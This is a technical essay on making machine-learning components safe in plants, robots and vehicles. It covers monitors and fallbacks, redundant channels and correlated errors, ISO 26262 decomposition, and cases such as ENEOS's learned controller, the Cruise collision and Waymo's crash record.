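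Winther and Fredriksen prefer the version with the safety function because they see adding AI there as mainly a reliability problem. They think the other version can work in many situations if the process changes slowly enough for the handover to happen in time.

The safety argument for the preferred version requires only that the AI and the monitor do not affect the safety function, and it leaves out how often that function has to act. In the earlier example, the vessel with a conventional controller had an uncontrolled overpressure once in 2,000 years on average. If the AI brought the pressure to the limit once a month, the interval would fall to 200 months, or about 17 years. If the monitor and the existing controller prevented 99 of every 100 of these demands, the interval would rise to about 1,700 years. The monitor therefore matters for safety in this version too, unless engineers design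 the safety function for monthly demands.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the shutdown function fail independently. If both read the same pressure sensor, a stuck reading would make both fail. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) require an analysis of such common-cause failures wherever a learned sensor and its monitor use similar input data.

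Adelard doubts that a conventional fallback will usually be available, because an AI component performs tasks that conventional systems cannot. It expects a person to take over instead. This doubt applies where staying safe means continuing the task, as when a car has to keep steering through traffic, but not to Winther and Fredriksen's plant, which already has a conventional controller, or to the truck, which only has to stop.

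### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they measure: the environment, the AI component's internal state (which Adelard calls its health), or the component's behaviour.

An environment monitor checks whether the system is still in its operating domain. This is easy when a simple sensor measures the relevant condition, as in Bloomfield and colleagues' example of a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. Checking whether a camera image shows a scene that the network can handle is much harder. The requirements may describe the domain only in general terms, and the training data partly determine where in that domain the network works well.

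Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to solve this problem by recognising inputs unlike the training data. Adelard advises against relying on them heavily, because they assume that the training data have the same distribution as the inputs in operation. If the training images contain too few crouching people, a detector built from them has the same gap. Fenn and colleagues add that many of these detectors are themselves learned. Inputs that resemble the training data but still cause errors are another problem, since nobody can specify them in advance.

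Adelard instead proposes restricting the operating domain to conditions that engineers can monitor, or changing the surroundings. A warehouse, for example, could install more lamps and a light meter. Restricting the AI to inputs it has already handled correctly in tests would be safer still, but would give up much of its ability to handle new ones.

Health monitors often use a confidence value. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how a network can learn to produce one. During training, the network gives an answer P and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the training program replaces the answer with

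cP + (1 − c)T

where T is the correct answer. A low confidence moves the result towards the correct answer, but the program also penalises low confidence. The network therefore learns to report it mainly where its own answer is likely to be wrong.

The value c is not a probability. Engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat the process whenever the model changes. Another method changes the input slightly many times and counts how often the answer stays the same. This method can fail on an unfamiliar object, because the model may give the same wrong answer for every variation. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a study that found more than 50 confidence measures for one task, estimating depth from stereo images.

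Adelard rejects the use of any such value in reliability calculations. In almost all cases, the health monitor is part of the AI component or depends on its outputs, so it is just as hard to assure. For example, a detector that misses a person in an aisle may also report high confidence that the aisle is empty. A low confidence value is still a good reason to slow down, but a high one should not count as evidence that the way is clear.

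Behaviour monitors check the AI's outputs, or the resulting state of the system, against fixed limits. They are the easiest monitors to assure because engineers can write the limits as ordinary rules, such as a maximum speed, a fence around a vehicle's permitted area or an interlock on a valve. But the tighter the limits, the less the AI can contribute. Adelard's solution is an operating envelope in which the system is both safe and effective, though the safe and effective regions may overlap very little. Limits can also depend on the environment. For example, a vehicle has to drive more slowly in bad weather, so a behaviour monitor may need an environment monitor to select the right limit.

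### Perception, safe states and frequent interventions

The truck's distance rule works only if the monitor can locate the person. A laser scanner can measure the distance to any object in its field of view, but it can't distinguish people from other objects, so the truck has to stop for pallets as well. If engineers used the learned detector to cancel stops for pallets, the detector would again be a standalone safety function, because nothing would stop the truck for a person the detector had classified as a pallet.

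Fenn and colleagues report a related objection from the developers of another architecture, who argue that the main system will always have better perception than its monitor. Sharing the main system's processed images would give the monitor more information, but the software that processes them would then need the same assurance as the monitor.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception and lets the learned and safety parts work together more closely. If the safety part uses information from the learned part, it becomes harder to show that an error in one cannot disable the other.

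A fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A truck can reach one by stopping, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The F-16 system could rely on one manoeuvre because rolling level and pulling up is a good response to most dives towards the ground. A car on a motorway has no such general manoeuvre. Braking hard may cause a rear-end collision, and pulling over requires finding a gap in traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues list less drastic recovery actions, such as correcting the course or reducing speed. Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, accepts that delegating safety from a learned component to other components makes those components more complex. For example, a fallback that has to find a gap in traffic may need learned perception too.

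The monitor can also intervene too often. Suppose people come within 4.14 metres of the truck 30 times an hour, and each stop lasts 20 seconds. The truck then stands still for ten minutes of every hour, and its operators have a reason to disable the monitor. Repeated hard braking also wears the brakes and so lengthens the stopping distance, on which the monitor's setting depends. Bloomfield and colleagues list excessive intervention by a monitor among the defects that can make the wider system unsafe.

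Engineers also have to decide when the monitor should return control to the learned controller. If it did so as soon as the distance exceeded 4.14 metres, the learned controller might accelerate towards the person again and trigger another stop. Engineers can set a larger return distance, such as 6 metres. They can also let the safe controller send information to the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this to reduce unnecessary handovers.

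### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The chemical company ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller for several years at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making the best use of waste heat. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

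ENEOS and Yokogawa replaced these adjustments with a controller based on reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The controller learned on a simulator the engineers built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The engineers then let it operate the valves directly, within rule-based limits. Control Global reported that Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told a conference the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation.

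In early 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller then remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. Control Global reported in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years.

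These results are impressive for productivity but much weaker evidence that the controller is safe by itself. Even if the controller had run for all four years (about 35,000 hours) without a dangerous failure, the 3/p rule would support only a claim of fewer than about 9 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, almost nine times the upper limit for SIL 1. The engineers also introduced a new version of the model in April 2022, so the 840 hours come from an earlier version. None of this undermines the plant's safety case if the interlocks provide the protection. But the published accounts do not report how often the rule-based limits or the interlocks had to act, a figure that would show whether the AI places more demands on them than the operators did.

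Operators needed time to adapt to the controller. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. This arrangement allows unusual commands as long as the column stays within its limits, but a nervous operator might still switch off a controller that is working well.

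The column suited a learned controller because it needed adjusting only about every 15 minutes and already had interlocks and a conventional control system. The controller also substitutes for a human operator.

### Robots with general-purpose policies

Robots are harder to contain when a learned policy trained on many tasks converts camera images and written instructions into movements. A conventional safety controller can still limit a robot arm's speed and force, keep it inside a fixed area and stop it when a scanner detects someone nearby. These limits do not depend on the task, so engineers can replace the policy without changing the limits. The Mantis Robotics arm, which operates without a fence, also combines AI with range-based detection.

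Such limits protect people mainly from being hit or crushed by the robot. A robot clearing a laboratory bench could move slowly, with nobody within reach, and still pour two incompatible chemicals into the same container. To prevent this, a monitor would need data on what each bottle contains, and other tasks would require other checks.

Adelard doubts that engineers could identify every sequence of actions available to a fully autonomous system, let alone determine which are safe. It therefore expects such systems to be limited to uses that don't affect safety or to places where external constraints limit what they can do, such as an enclosed space. For the laboratory robot, one such constraint could be removing incompatible chemicals from the bench before the robot starts work.

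## Machine learning as one of several redundant channels

Redundant channels do the same job in parallel, and a fixed rule combines their outputs. Each channel is a complete path from a sensor to a decision. This arrangement differs from a monitor, which overrules a learned component when a limit is near. In the robot cell, engineers could add a second camera with its own network, or a radar that also detects people, so that a miss by the first detector would not necessarily cause a collision.

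### Either channel or both

When two channels monitor a robot arm and either one can stop it, the arm hits someone only if both channels miss the person. Engineers call this voting rule "one out of two". Under "two out of two", both channels must agree before the arm stops, so a single miss is enough to cause a collision, but a false alarm in one channel doesn't stop the arm. "Two out of three" uses three channels and stops the arm when any two agree, which is a compromise between missed detections and spurious stops.

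The table assumes that each channel misses one approach in 1,000 and falsely reports a person three times an hour, for one second each time. It also assumes that all these errors are independent.

| Voting rule | Missed approaches | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 3 an hour |
| One out of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 an hour |
| Two out of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 hours |
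| Two out of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 67 hours |

A robot arm can always stop, so one-out-of-two voting, in which either channel can stop the arm, suits it if the site can tolerate the extra stops. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a similar rule on Swedish railways around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled the signals and any difference between them turned the lights red. Equipment that has to keep running needs at least three channels, so that a majority remains when one is wrong.

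Comparing channels is attractive for learned components because, as Doran (2020) notes in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, most neural networks that classify inputs have no "don't know" output. A disagreement between two networks can serve as one. Comparing their full labels helps reveal errors. For example, if one network labels a crouching worker a pallet and the other a trolley, the labels differ and the robot arm can stop. The comparison would not detect the error if the networks reported only "person" or "no person", because both would report "no person".

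### Why the failure rates do not multiply

The table's one-in-a-million figure is 0.001 times 0.001. Multiplying is misleading here, as it is with successive video frames, because some people are harder to detect than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect for programs that different people write to the same specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs such people might write that would fail on x. This makes θ a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

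P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two such programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the mean difficulty. The actual probability is that square plus the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative, so the programs fail independently on average only if every input is equally difficult.

The formula also fits two detectors that engineers develop separately by the same methods. Let 1 percent of approaches be hard, for instance because the worker is bent over a trolley, with a miss rate of 0.09. The other 99 percent are easy, with a miss rate of 0.0001. Each detector then misses

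0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000999

or about one approach in 1,000. Both miss

0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.000081

or about eight in 100,000, some 80 times the one in a million that independence predicts. Almost all the joint misses are hard approaches. When the first detector misses someone, the second misses the same person about one time in 12.

The second detector is still worth having because it cuts misses by a factor of 12. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the improvement expected under independence a voting arrangement achieves. For the second detector, that share is 92 percent. But the site's risk calculation would be wrong by a factor of 80 if it used the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

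Adding channels reduces the risk of failure less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the majority must be wrong on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model, 17 are needed. On inputs where more than half of the possible programs fail, each additional pair of programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

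Engineers make a comparable correction for hardware with the beta factor, the share of a channel's dangerous failures whose cause, such as moisture or a power surge, also disables the other channel. They commonly assume a beta factor of 1 to 10 percent for sensors. The two detectors in the example correspond to a beta factor of about 8 percent.

### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

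Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared mistakes occurred across both universities and were often subtle. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

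Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding tools in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. The main cause was again a geometry mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

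Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which they take as strong evidence that the method is useful. The drop in the mean somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the mean of 387, and voting easily removes such an outlier. Voting removed the individual mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one. The groups that still failed did so about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times.

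### Shared errors between neural networks

Neural networks that learn the same task might be expected to overlap even more than programs, since their developers often use similar data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* *to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured this with small networks on simple image sets. They used the correlation ρ between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each network misses a small fraction p of demands, then

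P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

For handwritten letters, two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58. Changing the architecture or the initial parameter values made almost no difference. Changing the input reduced the correlation most. The average was about 0.25 when each network received images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle.

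The last column of the table applies these correlations to two detectors that each miss 1,000 approaches in a million.

| How the two channels differ | Correlation | Joint misses per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | about 710 |
| Separate training images | 0.58 | about 580 |
| Different views of the object | 0.25 | about 250 |
| The hard and easy approaches above | 0.08 | 81 |
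| Independent errors | 0 | 1 |

The networks got roughly 10 to 30 percent of the images wrong in these toy tasks, so the exact values may not apply to a detector that misses one person in 1,000. The ranking is more useful, and it suggests that the example with 1 percent of hard approaches was optimistic for two networks that process the same camera image.

The networks' confidence did not distinguish correct answers from shared errors. On the letters where the two networks were most certain, almost all their errors coincided, although some of those errors may be wrong labels in the data. Adding more networks also did little to prevent shared errors. Five separately trained networks were each wrong on about 9 percent of the letters, and all five were wrong on about 4 percent, compared with about six in a million if their errors had been independent.

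Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the overlap by penalising networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty improved a pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent, a loss that outweighs the benefit.

Large models used as redundant channels can also share errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that select a point to click on a screen. Running GPT-6.1 a second time exposed 4 of its 23 errors, whereas running a different model exposed 14. But models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture tend to share more wrong answers. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly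 stated connection, that gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions both got wrong.

### Choosing and demonstrating diversity

The experiments support using different sensors rather than different networks. Serban goes further and considers truly different redundancy impossible for object recognition, because only neural networks are accurate enough and they share the same weaknesses. This warning is fair for two networks that use the same camera, but too strong for a robot cell, where a laser scanner can detect that something is near the arm without recognising it.

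Channels with different sensors can fail together less often than independent channels would. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to channels that find the same demands hard. If the hard demands differ, the variance is replaced by the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. For instance, a camera and a radar could both have the miss rates from the example, but the hard 1 percent could be poorly lit people for the camera and people standing next to metal racks for the radar. If these groups don't overlap, both sensors miss the same approach only about once in five million approaches.

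Engineers can't infer such a result from the parts list, so they have to run both channels on the same approaches and count joint misses. Random approaches are inefficient for this. With the two similar detectors, 1,000 random approaches would probably show no joint misses, while 1,000 approaches by workers bent over trolleys would show about eight. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends splitting the data by known common causes, such as darkness or fog, and estimating the failure probabilities separately for each. Engineers then weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

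Errors should be counted per person rather than per image. If two people stand in the cell and each of two detectors finds a different one, both detectors err on the same image, but together they find everyone. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures for individual objects for this reason.

Engineers cannot build a test set for a common cause that nobody has thought of, so the remaining protection is to test the pair as a single device, which takes about 3/p approaches without a joint miss. Maintenance can also undo diversity that engineers have demonstrated. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this effect in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Retraining both detectors on the same collection of missed people could have the same result.

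### Cameras, radar and lidar in vehicles

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each is supposed to detect everything the car must avoid. The company argues that keeping the systems separate makes validation far easier, because each can be held to a lower standard than a single combined system.

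The argument works well if the systems fail independently. If the limit is one missed obstacle in 100 million demands, a direct test needs 300 million demands without a miss. Two independent systems can meet that limit if each misses no more than one demand in 10,000, and by Gottschalk and colleagues' method, about 37,000 demands for each system are enough to show this. But if their failures had a correlation of only 0.01, both systems would miss together in about one demand in a million, which is 100 times the limit.

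Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation is low enough takes nearly as much data as testing the whole system directly, about 270 million demands in this example. They also estimate that, in the most favourable case, showing that automated perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between the systems would raise it to 37 billion.

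The claim that each system can be validated to a lower standard therefore depends on how much their failures overlap, which its supporters can't readily measure. A camera and a radar should fail together less often than two cameras, since low sun that blinds a camera does not affect a radar. But they may still fail together for other reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to calibration faults, which put objects in the wrong place although each sensor appears healthy, and to software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. The benefit also disappears if one network processes the data from all the sensors, because that network counts as a single channel for testing purposes.

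Tesla takes the opposite position and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its best-known reasons are that people drive by sight and that when radar and cameras disagree, the software has to select which one to use. Extra sensors also add cost, calibration work and more parts that can fail.

Disagreement between the camera and radar systems is a serious problem because a car on a motorway has no safe state as simple as that of a robot arm. If either system can trigger full braking, the car brakes for the false alarms of both, but if both must agree, it fails to brake for any obstacle that one of them misses. A designer could let either system slow the car gently and require both for hard braking, though the car would then react later to some real obstacles. Taking out the radar removes the evidence that one of the sensors was wrong, without resolving the disagreement. Human drivers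 show that driving by sight is possible, but not that a particular network detects obstacles well enough. Eight cameras are also not independent channels, since the same fog can impair them all. A camera-only design therefore needs direct evidence about the whole system, with all the testing this requires.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 9 allows decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between elements and develop those elements to lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one ASIL C and one ASIL A requirement, or one ASIL D requirement and one with no ASIL, developed under ordinary quality management.

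Each element must be able to fulfil the original safety requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. Engineers must analyse whether one cause could disable both and whether a failure of one could spread to the other. Two copies of the same software are not sufficiently independent. The targets for random hardware failures still apply to the whole arrangement.

Engineers cannot use decomposition to justify multiplying miss rates, because an ASIL is mainly a set of development requirements. Using two networks is not enough to reach ASIL B. For machine learning, the easiest split to defend assigns ASIL D to the conventional element and quality management to the learned one, because the conventional element then carries the whole safety requirement.

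Morikawa and Matsubara explore a bolder design with at least three learned components, which use different kinds of input or differ in model, training data and development team. They note that ISO 26262 generally treats combinations of three or more independent faults as safe, and suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs could fall under this rule if the components really do work independently. Independence can fail badly when components share the same input, as it did with the five networks that were all wrong on 4 percent of the letters. Morikawa and Matsubara also expect that each component may still need measures against systematic failures at the original level.

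ISO/PAS 8800 extends the analysis to errors that occur when nothing is broken. Its scope, published by BSI, covers "output insufficiencies" of AI elements as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. Anyone arguing for two learned channels therefore has to account for people whom both networks fail to detect, in addition to shared power supplies and software faults. The specification supplements ISO 26262 and does not change its decomposition scheme.

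### A learned component that checks conventional sensors

Machine learning can also support redundancy by checking conventional sensors. Doran mentions networks that predict the readings of unreliable sensors in process control. He considers this use non-critical even in a critical process, because conventional rules can limit or discard the prediction.

On the pressure vessel, a network could estimate the pressure from temperature and flow and raise an alarm when the sensor drifts. If the alarm sends a technician or closes the valve, a false alarm wastes time or interrupts production. But if the alarm can exclude the sensor from the vote, a wrong estimate can disable a working shutdown function.

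The safety calculation can also depend on the network even if no one has given it control. If the pressure sensor has one dangerous failure in 100 years and technicians test it once a year, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The sensor is then out of action on about one demand in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the network finds 90 percent of the failures within a day, the figure improves to about one in 2,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. If it finds only half of them, the figure is one in 400, which is still SIL 2. An engineer who claims SIL 3 therefore has to prove the network's detection rate on real sensor faults, and a well-maintained sensor has very few of those to test it on.

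## Machine learning in place of the human operator

The detector that replaced the worker at the window of the robot cell could not detect a leaking hose, which she might have noticed. Drivers and plant operators also do unlisted safety work like this. When a learned component replaces them, that work stops unless engineers identify it and assign it to something or someone else.

### What an operator does for safety

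Developers would list steering, braking and watching the traffic first among a lorry driver's tasks. The driver also protects people in ways that no manual fully describes.

| Safety task | What a lorry driver might do |
|---|---|
| Notice the unforeseen | Drop back because a mattress is working loose on the car ahead |
| Judge when a rule does not fit | Cross a solid line to keep clear of a fallen cyclist |
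| Compensate for failed equipment | Slow down with the gears and the handbrake when the brake pedal goes soft |
| Act after an accident | Stay put, look under the lorry and call an ambulance |
| Answer for the outcome | Explain the decision to the police, and perhaps lose the licence |

Being held responsible for the outcome also affects how people drive, because someone who could go to prison has a reason to slow down outside a school. The threat of punishment doesn't deter a network, so the incentive has to apply to the company that trains and operates it.

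Some substitutions leave most of these tasks with people. At ENEOS, the learned controller took over two valves while the operators stayed in the control room. But a driverless lorry has nobody on board. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that industry safety standards concentrate on hazards already identified and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. Without that person, the developer also becomes responsible for hazards that were not identified.

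### Why the specification is incomplete and the safe state varies

People are good at pursuing goals that nobody has fully defined. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of driving from York to London, where the driver fills in the details on the way. In a driverless car, the developer or the training data must determine those details in advance, such as how much to slow down beside a row of parked cars. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental challenge of autonomy, because the machine makes decisions without the understanding of the world that people acquire growing up.

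An incomplete specification matters more for a vehicle than for a robot arm, because a vehicle cannot always stop safely when it is in doubt. A lorry can stop safely in a car park, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous, and stopping in front of an ambulance may endanger a patient by delaying treatment. The safe state depends on where the vehicle is and what has just happened, and working it out is part of the human judgement that the machine has to replace.

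### Six premises

The argument for replacing the operator has six premises:

1. Engineers have found every safety task the operator performed.
2. They have given each task to the machine or to another safeguard, or have narrowed the operating domain so that the task no longer arises.
3. The equipment can always reach a safe state.
4. Its accident rate meets an absolute target or beats a stated human benchmark.
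5. The comparison with people is fair.
6. The results still hold after each software update.

The first premise is hard to defend because operators do some of their safety work without noticing it, so interviews will not reveal it. McDermid and colleagues address this with a method that works through the hazards scenario by scenario and then traces the consequences of each possible failure. Engineers can also watch operators at work and record everything they do for safety.

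Under the 3/p rule, observers who see no unlisted task in 299 shifts can claim with 95 percent confidence that such tasks arise in fewer than one shift in 100. A fleet of 1,000 lorries that each work one shift a day could still meet up to ten unlisted tasks every day. The list therefore has to stay open to additions after the vehicles enter service, and the vehicles need a tolerable response to situations that are not on it.

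Narrowing the operating domain shortens the list, but conditions can move outside the domain while the vehicle is on the road, for instance when it starts to snow. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended domain. They require a separate argument for safety outside it wherever handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

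### Driverless metros

Engineers can do much to make driverless trains safe by changing their surroundings. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, where barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the movement of trains. They report that such railways have good safety records.

On an ordinary line, a driver watches for people on the track and obeys signals. On a driverless metro, barriers keep people off the track, which removes much of the need to watch for them, and the signalling system makes the train obey signals. Many metros also have platform-edge doors that open only when a train is in the station. These systems don't need a neural network to recognise what is on the track, because people and objects should not be there. Staff still do some of the driver's other tasks. On the Docklands Light Railway, for example, a member of staff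 travels on the train and can help passengers in an emergency.

Controlling access to the track does not remove every hazard. If someone gets onto an open line once a month, barriers that prevent 99 of every 100 such entries would still let a person onto the track about once every eight years. Engineers would have to decide whether that is rare enough to do without a lookout, but that decision would depend on the barriers, which they can inspect and test.

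The metros' record is therefore good evidence for automation in controlled surroundings, but little evidence about whether a machine can replace a driver's eyes and judgement on an open street. A city cannot fence off every road, but a mine or a warehouse can often reserve a route for its vehicles, and doing so avoids the hardest parts of the safety argument.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

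On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the dragging probably injured her further.

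According to Cruise's recall report, the software had classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a collision of that type. The rule was wrong in this case because a person was under the car, but it is sensible after a minor collision between two cars, since a vehicle that blocks a lane can cause another crash.

A human driver could also have failed to avoid the first impact. But a driver who has just hit someone and can no longer see her knows that she must be close by, and most drivers would not move until they had found her. The Cruise software did not infer this. It represented the collision incorrectly, and its decision followed correctly from that error. McDermid and colleagues analyse understanding and decision-making separately, since a vehicle can also make a bad decision when its representation of its surroundings is perfect.

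Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind. A rule to stay put after any contact would create other dangers, for example if the car stopped on a tram line or blocked a fire engine. Cruise had already had an injury crash with a fire truck in August 2023, after which California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked it to halve its active fleet (Koopman, 2024). The third premise therefore requires both working brakes and a vehicle that, after an accident, has information about where people are or can get it before moving.

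The collision also shows how accountability changes when a car has no driver. Police can question the driver after an ordinary accident, but here the company held most of the evidence, and its first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise stopped all driverless operation. It later paid penalties over the incomplete reporting.

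### Choosing the human benchmark

An absolute target sets a maximum accident rate regardless of how safely people drive, while a human benchmark requires the machine to be at least as safe as human drivers. Safety researchers call the second requirement a positive risk balance, and Koopman and Widen trace it to the ethical rules a German government commission published in 2017.

Human driving is an attractive benchmark because it reflects a risk that society already lives with, but nobody certified human drivers as safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparison with an uncertified baseline supports only the claim "no worse than before". Such a claim comes from statistical inference and is weaker than a deduction from a checked design.

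Koopman asks which human driver the machine should outperform. By his figures, alcohol plays a part in 28 percent of American road deaths and speed in 26 percent, a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times more safely than a 16-year-old, and the death rate per mile varies between states by a factor of 3.4. Newer cars also have safety features that older ones lack.

Whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose drunk drivers account for 28 percent of deaths and 2 percent of miles driven. The remaining drivers account for 72 percent of deaths and 98 percent of miles, so their death rate per mile is about 73 percent of the average. A driverless car with a death rate at 80 percent of the average would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober driver.

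Teoh and colleagues accept comparisons with either the average driver or an attentive one as legitimate. The average shows how replacing today's drivers would change the number of crashes, while an attentive driver shows how well a person could do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses the average because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert. It also knows of no public data on taxi crashes and mileage that cover a wide range of outcomes. This gap matters because many passengers would otherwise have been driven by a professional.

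### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest published record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | What counts | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
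| Serious injury or worse | The police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag inflates in any vehicle involved | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Any reported injury | Anyone involved is reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. For the "any injury" row, Waymo also raises the human rate on the assumption that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the difference would still be about 74 percent.

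Waymo's percentages imply three serious crashes, compared with 58 for average drivers over the same distance. Because three is a small number, the size of the reduction is uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval, based on the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, puts it between about 85 and 99 percent. For all injury crashes, the percentages imply 183 crashes compared with 1,024, and the interval is about 79 to 85 percent. Both intervals ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark.

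Waymo's own researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises its results as an injury crash rate 80 percent lower than the human benchmark and a police-reported crash rate 55 percent lower. A second paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its mileage, which combines many versions of the software, is just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

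Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, independently compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts during those years, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

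The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

The study's judgements about which crashes to count affect its result less than one might expect. Police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers had classed as not worth reporting. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes were counted, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and the rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

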